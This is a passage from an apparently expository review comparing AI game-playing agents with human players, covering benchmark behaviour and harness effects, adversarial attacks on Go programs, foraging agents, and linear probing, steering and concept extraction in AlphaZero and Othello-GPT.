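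To see how much players varied their approach, Li and colleagues compared the actions in consecutive attempts. Their similarity score is twice the number of matching actions, in order, divided by the total number of actions in both attempts. If a player does A, B, C, D and then A, B, C, E, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. People averaged 0.54, and agents using the language model Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.66. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

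Some agents in the records settled on a plan too early. In a game about combining gems, one agent told itself never to combine valuable gems again after a single attempt failed. It then kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791. People also stopped exploring. In a game about working out the rules of an unfamiliar machine, the two best human players ran dozens of tests in their early attempts and almost none in the later ones. An agent playing the same game wrote programs to infer the rules and got full marks.

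The human figures come from the top three players in each game, so they don't show how agents compare with ordinary people. Choosing players by their best score also favours those who recovered from a setback. The average participant's best score was 43.6, on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated result, while the agents in the behavioural comparison averaged between 50.7 and 66.1. The recovery rates are based on only 39 setbacks for people and 238 for agents. Even if each setback were independent of the others, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

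Results on another set of unfamiliar games show how quickly such comparisons can go out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its visual games. An April revision of the foundation's paper listed 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score by an AI model. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a verified score of 30.16% for that model on the semi-private games.

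*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, for instance by storing what has happened so far and carrying out the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model.

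None of these scores shows how a player reached a decision, but response times can help. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets people play in the same simulated worlds that researchers use to train agents. In one study, people learned routes through a maze and then had to reach an object they had seen on the way but never gone to. They often reused part of an old route even when it was not the shortest, and their response times suggested that they were recalling a stored solution rather than planning a new one. The researchers then built an agent that practises reaching goals it passes but doesn't pursue. It explained both the routes and the response times better than earlier models.

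Another way to measure human likeness is to ask people. Carvalho and colleagues also describe an agent that learned a cooperative cooking game by playing only with itself, across millions of different kitchens. People who cooked with it rated it as more human-like than a competing agent, although the competitor completed more of the tasks. One reason may be that the self-taught agent bumped into them less often. Apparently, being easy to work with can make an agent seem human-like even if it learned without human examples.

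### What Go players found strange

The best-known case of a move that no person was expected to make is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver recalls that Go players learn from an early age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a person playing the move at about one in 10,000.

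By the standard of move matching, the move was about as far from human play as a good move can be. But human play has changed since. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable, and it has become part of what people know about Go. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered human *joseki*, or corner patterns, and then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals have since adopted some of these replacements, so its corner play would look more human-like today than it did at the time, although the program hasn't changed.

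Superhuman Go programs also make mistakes that few people would make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which learned by self-play. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

In its most effective attack, the program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In Go, a player captures connected stones by filling every empty point next to them. KataGo often responds too late to save the ring, whereas a competent human player would usually see the danger. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

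Self-play may help explain the weakness. A copy of KataGo that misses threats to such rings is unlikely to set up the attack, so the training games would provide few chances to learn the defence. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, which recalls the image networks whose errors were more like each other's than like people's.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes three attempts to remove the weakness. One network was a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the attack to its training, another went through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a third had a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but new opponents trained against each one still found ways to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to deal with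 particular examples but not the general idea, which a person can grasp once the trick is explained.

However, the attacking program had an unfair advantage, because it could practise against a fixed version of KataGo for as long as it needed. A human player would not play millions of losing games without changing strategy. People may also have weaknesses that a patient enough opponent could find. But people mostly don't have this particular weakness, and it could not be seen in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents.

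### Agents that forage like animals

People are not always the most useful comparison. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only a small area around itself and must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food becomes scarce where the agent has eaten and takes time to return. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum, and each episode takes place in a new landscape.

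At the start of an episode, successful agents looped out from their starting point and back, each time in a new direction, until they had covered much of the area. Then they travelled more directly between food patches they had found. Ants and bees explore in similar loops, and mice in an unfamiliar maze also switch from exploring to revisiting. No single factor determined which patch an agent chose. In a later account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had found more food.

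The agents weren't rewarded for exploring in loops, so the landscape and the need to survive probably encouraged this behaviour. But the researchers had designed ForageWorld to resemble the problems that foraging animals face. In some experiments they also trained the agent to keep track of its position, as many animals do, and they say this encouraged animal-like behaviour. The training improved survival in large landscapes but made little difference in small ones. The agents' paths resemble those of insects mainly in their general shape, which doesn't show that agents and insects find their way by the same method.

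The agents' average reward would not have revealed any of this, because it rose during training whatever strategy they were learning. The researchers had to divide long paths into stages and test which features of a patch predicted a return. Even then, Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that an agent heading for food might be following a plan, relying on memory from one moment to the next, or using a simple rule of thumb. It is very difficult to tell which from behaviour alone.

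### When the test is responsible

Animal psychologists have long known that an animal may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Elephants, for example, had done badly on tests that required reaching for food with a stick. An elephant has to hold the stick in its trunk, which it also needs for smelling and feeling the food. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) placed food out of reach of an elephant called Kandula. He did not use sticks to get it, but he pushed a large plastic cube into position and stood on it.

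In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance to AI. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under particular conditions. A person and a machine can therefore perform differently even if they have the same competence. Firestone recommends giving both the same limitations where possible, or adapting the task so that each can show what it can do.

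Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear example, because only the harness changed. In Learn2Play Bench, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average best score of 57.0 in one harness and 74.3 in another. A researcher who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model had failed to learn, when much of the difficulty came from the software around it. Li and colleagues also note that ARC-AGI-3 results depend partly on how well a model handles images, which is separate from its ability to learn a new rule.

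Unequal conditions can also favour agents. Some agents in Learn2Play Bench could write and run programs, while the students were not allowed to use code. The agent that worked out the machine's rules with a program may therefore have reasoned no better than the students.

The best way to tell whether a difference comes from the test is to change the test and see whether the difference remains. Astra's shortfall on ARC-AGI-3 almost disappeared with a different harness, so it was mostly a gap in performance rather than competence. KataGo still had difficulty with rings of stones after extra training and a change of network design, which makes a real gap in competence much more likely.

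## Testing for human concepts inside a network

Grandmasters usually explain their moves using concepts such as material (the value of each side's pieces) or king safety. AlphaZero's network outputs no explanations, so researchers look for these concepts in its activations. Their most common tool is the linear probe, a simple model they train to predict a chosen property from those activations.

### How a linear probe works

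Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AlphaZero's network represents the fact that the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. The researcher collects many chess positions and labels each one 1 if the capture is possible and 0 if it is not, which a short program can do. The next step is to run the network on every position and record the activations at one layer. AlphaZero has 16,384 of them per layer. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of these activations to the labels:

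*g*(**z**) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *z*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe does not change the network. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a position's activations lie along it.

A flexible enough probe could learn to compute the answer itself, which would reveal nothing about the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept their probes simple. They added a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …), which makes a probe sparse, meaning most of its weights become zero. They then scored each probe on positions it had not seen. For numerical concepts, the score was *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they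 rescaled accuracy so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

A probe's high score means little without a control, because the network's input already contains all the information about the position. The network can only make that information easier to read. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw input or to an untrained network, and check whether a probe on the trained network scores higher. McGrath and colleagues used both controls. They also replaced the labels with random numbers, and those probes scored zero at every layer.

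### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tested 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and types of pawn structure. They took positions from 100,000 games in a database of human chess and fitted most probes to between 50,000 and 100,000 of these positions. They fitted separate probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million steps of training.

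Training made many of the concepts much easier to detect. By 64,000 steps, *r*² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position exceeded 0.75 from about the tenth layer. For many concepts, scores rose over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. The rise is gradual partly because each step of the network's computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to compute that a bishop attacks a queen across the board.

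The researchers also used the values of human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result, to see which concepts mattered to that estimate and when. When they used only piece counts, the weight for each piece settled close to the value beginners learn. Much of the change came in a short period early in training.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to help predict AlphaZero's estimate |
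| 10,000–30,000 | Material gained most of its importance |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings appeared |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts became easier to read, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight |
| 128,000 | Piece values were close to the conventional ones |

While the network was learning openings, the combined probability it gave to four common replies to 1. e4 (advancing the king's pawn two squares) rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn about material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results, and described a similar order. He found that the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude understanding of material, the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp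 of it, and the one from 64,000 was better at judging king safety.

The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but opening preferences were less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two runs gave the Berlin defence reply a probability of around 90%, and two others gave it less than 8%. McGrath and colleagues also found that AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas recorded human play started with an overwhelming preference for 1. e4 and broadened over five centuries. However, the human records come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

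Some concepts were hard to read at every stage, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. AlphaZero may have little use for this number, or the method may fail to detect it. Pawns usually outnumber other pieces on the board, so information about them may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

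Other concepts became harder to read in deeper layers. In well-trained versions of the network, scores for Stockfish's measures of threats and material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may have discarded this information after using it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

### A concept in an unexpected form

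Othello-GPT shows how a linear probe can miss a concept that a network represents clearly. Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players place black or white discs and flip any enemy discs trapped between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The network had to predict a legal next move, but the researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Unlike AlphaZero, it was not trained to win, but its data recorded no human choices either.

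The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. For another version, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. That version still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. It could not have memorised all the games in the test, so the researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

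Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and about 27% of the time on an untrained one, so training the network appeared to help them only a little. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but about 25% on the untrained one. The trained network therefore encoded the board state, apparently in a nonlinear form.

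*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the researchers labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were then up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for the labels black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the same two sets of labels and found that the "mine" and "yours" labels worked even in a one-layer version of the network.

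Simple algebra shows why a linear probe can read "mine" but not "black". Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if *m* × *t* = +1 and white if *m* × *t* = −1. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* can only compute *am* + *bt* + *c*. Its results for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, as do its results for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*.

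A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of probe, trained with one set of labels, did not detect the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a probe must be to read it. Even the right kind of probe can fail if the fitting procedure doesn't find a solution that works. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a probe could have matched the network's own score by copying its output layer, but the fitting procedure often did not find this solution.

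### From reading a concept to changing it

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The information may play no part in the output, or the probe may be reading something that only accompanies the concept. Researchers can find out by intervening, which means deliberately changing something and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Changing a chess position to test for one concept often changes others too, because concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so any change in the network's output might be due to either the queen's safety or the check.

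Researchers can instead change the activations directly. In activation patching, they record activations while the network processes one input, then insert some of them while it processes another. If the output moves towards the one for the first input, the inserted activations carry something the network uses. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction **d**, often taken from a probe, to the activations **x**:

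**x**′ = **x** + α**d**

The number α sets the strength of the push.

Nanda and colleagues steered Othello-GPT to test whether it used the board that their probes had found. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without this change. The network therefore uses these directions, but it may also have another way to find legal moves. Late in the game, it often had the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty.

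The evidence about AlphaZero is weaker because McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on its activations. They worried that a large change might produce values the network never normally encounters and make its later computations incoherent. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found similar concepts in AlphaZero-style agents for the board game Hex, and added behavioural tests to connect those concepts with how the agents played.

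Interventions can also expose a bad probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model. They then patched activations along each probe's direction. For example, they could give the model the name of someone born in the 1920s but insert the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, the decade it predicted should have moved towards the 1980s.

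| How they chose the direction | Error reading the birth year | Error in the decade after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty on its weights | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty chosen by patching | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the effect of patching | 0.69 | 6.4 |

These are average squared errors. The probe that read birth years best on the data used to fit it had no useful effect, since the error without any patching was also 13.7. To see why, take directions along which the activations vary independently of each other. The probe's weight on one of them is

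*w* = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, here on the squares of the weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that hardly varies. If λ/*n* is 0.1, the weights become about 0.48 and 0.01.

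Testing on new examples revealed this problem in Llama, but not in a small network that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that network, the probe without a penalty predicted unseen examples better than the penalised one, but had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the results of an intervention. They tested only two networks, and even their best probes gave only partial control. McGrath and colleagues penalised their probes' weights, but chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy. The new result is a good reason to test AlphaZero's probes by intervention, but not to assume that they fail.

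Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes ten cases in which a direction steered a language model towards an answer that a simple decoder could not read in its activations. A nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of these cases, but no decoder the researchers tried worked in the other five.

### How the choice of examples matters

In Othello-GPT, changing the labels turned a failed probe into a nearly perfect one. The choice of positions also affects a probe's results. McGrath and colleagues found an activation in AlphaZero's first layer that responded to a pattern of pieces near the centre of the board. Across grandmaster games, it was also correlated with rooks in the corners, which were too far away to affect it, because the pattern mostly occurs in certain openings, before the rooks have moved. A probe can pick up correlations like this and appear to have found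 a concept.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) took positions from the agents' own games instead of expert games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) added 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position, so that memorised openings would not help. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in the text given to a language model, then tested them on a type of error left out of training. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by using superficial clues, such as the size of a number.

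Another check is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on these, its success on the real labels is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the network represents. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used this control with its nonlinear probes and caught six cases that would otherwise have counted as successes.

The main objection to probing is that it finds only what people thought to look for, and none of these checks addresses it. Schut and colleagues argue that studying a machine through human concepts limits what we can discover about it. McGrath and colleagues' results support this argument. Most scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, so they concluded that the concepts they tested mainly covered its earlier layers. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing things they didn't test for. AlphaZero could therefore contain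 every human concept they tested and still rely mostly on others.

Even so, a probe's mistakes can reveal something its labels leave out. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out captures in the middle of an exchange because its search will follow them to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network probably has to account for them. The researchers found this difference by testing only for Stockfish's score, but they still had to start from a human concept, so finding concepts that have no human label requires other methods.

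## Extracting AlphaZero's own concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from a list of human ones. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which in practice means something one player can pass on to another that helps the second player solve new problems. After finding candidates inside the network, they tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players.

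### Comparing the chosen line with the rejected ones

The record of AlphaZero's search shows which continuation of a game it rated best. If a plan has a reason behind it, something should distinguish the chosen line of play from the rejected ones, such as more active pieces for White. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations that captures this difference, much as a linear probe does, but without labels.

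They started with a position, the line AlphaZero chose from it, and a worse line that it had considered. Let **z**<sub>*t*</sub>⁺ be the activations in one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**<sub>*t*</sub>⁻ the activations after *t* moves of the worse one. The concept is the vector **v** that solves this problem:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub>⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub>⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

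Here *T* is the length of the line, and **v** · **z** is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a probe. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes **v** sparse. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so a useful solution needs an extra requirement, such as a gap of at least 1 between the two sides.

Suppose a layer has only three activations and each line is two moves long. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 1, −1) after the first move and (2, −1, 3) after the second. The smallest vector that produces a gap of at least 1 both times is (0.5, 0, 0). The method therefore picks out the first activation, which is higher in the chosen line throughout, and gives no weight to the other two, which are each higher after one move and lower after the other.

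A real layer can have thousands of activations, but one pair of lines provides only a few conditions, so many vectors will fit them by chance. The researchers added conditions by comparing the chosen line with other rejected lines, some of which branched off at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also dropped pairs that the search had rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between those might be arbitrary.

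To find advanced ideas, the researchers used two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart. By the standard rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move, since the stronger one had presumably learned something late in training that mattered there.

### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

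Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help a weaker player. They collected other positions in which the same vector scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They used these positions, which they call prototypes, as chess puzzles whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

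The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that preferred the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This student could already play chess but apparently didn't know the concept. The researchers trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

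A student might improve just because its teacher is stronger, whichever positions it studies, so the researchers taught other students with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that studied a concept's prototypes learned to solve its puzzles faster than students that studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students taught with prototypes did as well on the test puzzles as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

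This control matters because AlphaZero chooses lines it rates as favorable. A direction that only tracked which side was better could satisfy many of the conditions on **v** without representing any particular idea. The faster learning suggests that the vectors represent something more specific. But students taught with prototypes also improved more than the control students on random positions, so they probably also learned some general chess skill.

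The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To filter out concepts that people already used, the researchers next compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If a layer had two activations and the second was always twice the first, the rank would be 1, because you could calculate either from the other.

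In layer 19, the last in the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. This difference of 412 doesn't seem to come from greater variety in the input, because the raw board descriptions had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730. The difference was smaller in the layer that produces the move probabilities, where the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544.

The researchers treat rank as an informal indication of how many concepts the games contain, but it is a very rough one, because an extra direction may not correspond to anything useful. AlphaZero's network was also trained on its own games, so it may simply respond in more varied ways to positions like those in them. The rank comparison helped the researchers choose which layers to search, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero has chess knowledge that people lack.

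They then scored the novelty of each concept separately. From each set of games they extracted basis vectors, a list of independent directions from which other vectors can be built by adding multiples together. They used *k* of these to rebuild the concept vector **v** as closely as possible and compared the errors:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖**v** − Σ β<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>human</sup>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖**v** − Σ γ<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>AlphaZero</sup>‖²

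The **u**'s are the basis vectors, and β and γ are the coefficients that fit best. A positive score means that the concept can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together the two filters left about 1.7% of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729).

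An idea counts as "new" in this test if it is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom get to use. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games even when they represent familiar ideas. The best check was whether strong players already knew what to do.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004% of players and had all held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which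 concept a puzzle came from.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The reported gains correspond to 5, 3, 2 and 1 more puzzles solved, raising the total from 13 to 24. The fourth player's gain of 6 percentage points fits a score of 7 out of 16, since 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9. The final total is therefore out of either 51 or 52. Either way, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to just under half.

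All four players improved, but the sample is small. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to improve or decline, the chance of at least eight improving would be about 5%. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because players gain or lose whole puzzles, and any set of whole-number changes that fits the reported results has a standard error of at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

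A more serious weakness is that the researchers report no control group of players. By the third phase, the grandmasters had learned that the answer to these puzzles was often a strange-looking move, and this alone could have helped them. The researchers acknowledge the possibility but argue that elite players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. However, a player in a normal game can't be sure that such a move exists. A better design, based on the experiments with student networks, would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before attempting the same final puzzles.

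A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found an equally good alternative would get no credit. Because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, matching its move is a reasonable sign of good play in most positions. A match can't show whether the player had the same reason for the move. But the final puzzles were new, so the players couldn't have solved them just by remembering AlphaZero's answers.

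### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move in an opening. He put a bishop on e3, which develops it and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. White seems to have taken two moves to do what the grandmaster did in one, while Black has made an extra pawn move.

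That pawn move decides the game. A few moves later, White captures a knight with a pawn and lets Black's bishop take the queen, then captures the bishop. By the piece values beginners learn, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

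The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards. The new idea seemed to be provoking this weakness so that White could later sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but players usually sacrifice the queen for an immediate gain. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn right beside its own king. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea there "not natural".

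Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They loosely describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and limit the opponent's plans. They also built a graph connecting it to concepts that already have names, which linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are useful clues, but they don't give players a rule for when to look for such a plan.

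An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's pawn advance to g4 in one of the concept's puzzles but missed its pawn advance to a4 in another. With so few puzzles per concept, it's hard to tell whether a player failed to grasp an idea or happened to get harder positions.

### Familiar ideas with different priorities

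The researchers suspect that AlphaZero and grandmasters differ mainly in when they apply an idea. People learn principles, such as keeping the king safe and not giving up valuable pieces, that narrow the plans they consider. AlphaZero learned its own associations between positions and ideas, so it may consider a plan that a person would dismiss. In another of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

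Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do. This is compatible with McGrath and colleagues' finding that its piece values settled near the conventional ones, because those values are averages over many positions. Two players can agree that a queen is usually worth nine pawns and still disagree about when to sacrifice the queen.

Different aims may also explain some of the gap. AlphaZero searches for the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, whereas a human player may choose a slightly worse move that a tired opponent will find difficult.

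On this reading, the concepts are outside human knowledge only because people had not combined familiar ideas in these ways. The phrase "superhuman knowledge" suggests more than that, although the researchers define it to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Poker offers a similar case. Dharna and colleagues recall that Libratus, a program that beat champion players in 2017, made very large bets that top players did not use at the time. Every player already knew that such bets were legal.

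The study does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the researchers searched only for concepts that a sparse, linear vector could represent and selected those that a weaker network could learn from examples. An idea that depends on calculating thousands of lines, or that takes a complicated nonlinear form, would probably not have reached the grandmasters.

### What Go players learned

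Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years, which provides evidence on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns in the process. Players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, and as they improved, players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation.

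Many other things changed for Go players during those 71 years, so timing alone doesn't show that the programs were responsible. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI's effect on elite chess players, mentions two earlier papers on Go that provide further evidence. In one, the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players improving more. In the other, Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the program did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers are a comparison group that kept playing without AI help, which the grandmaster experiment lacked. Their lives presumably differed from other players' in other ways too, but the result makes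 it more likely that access to the program caused the improvement.

However, better moves do not necessarily mean better understanding. A player who memorises a program's recommendations will score well when a similar program judges the moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched such programs' choices much more often since 2017, and raises the possibility that people are copying them.

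Go players also copied one another before they had strong programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was gaining popularity in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable winning record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised it, and it soon vanished from professional play. Many players probably dropped it on his authority, without working out for themselves what was wrong with it. A program stronger than any human player could influence players in this way even more.

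Beheim studied 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and found that AI had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in their opening moves. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because they looked at decisions throughout the game, while Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, where there are only a few standard choices. Both results fit the idea that people and programs agree on much of the basic strategy and differ more in how they apply it to complicated positions.

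### Results that people can use but not explain

Chess and Go are unusually good settings for learning from a machine because the rules are fixed, the programs can show what would happen after any alternative move, and professionals have spent their lives studying the game. Scientific discoveries may be harder to learn from. Dharna and colleagues mention work by the physicist Mario Krenn and others in which algorithms designed quantum optics experiments. People at first dismissed these designs as impossible, but researchers later confirmed that they worked.

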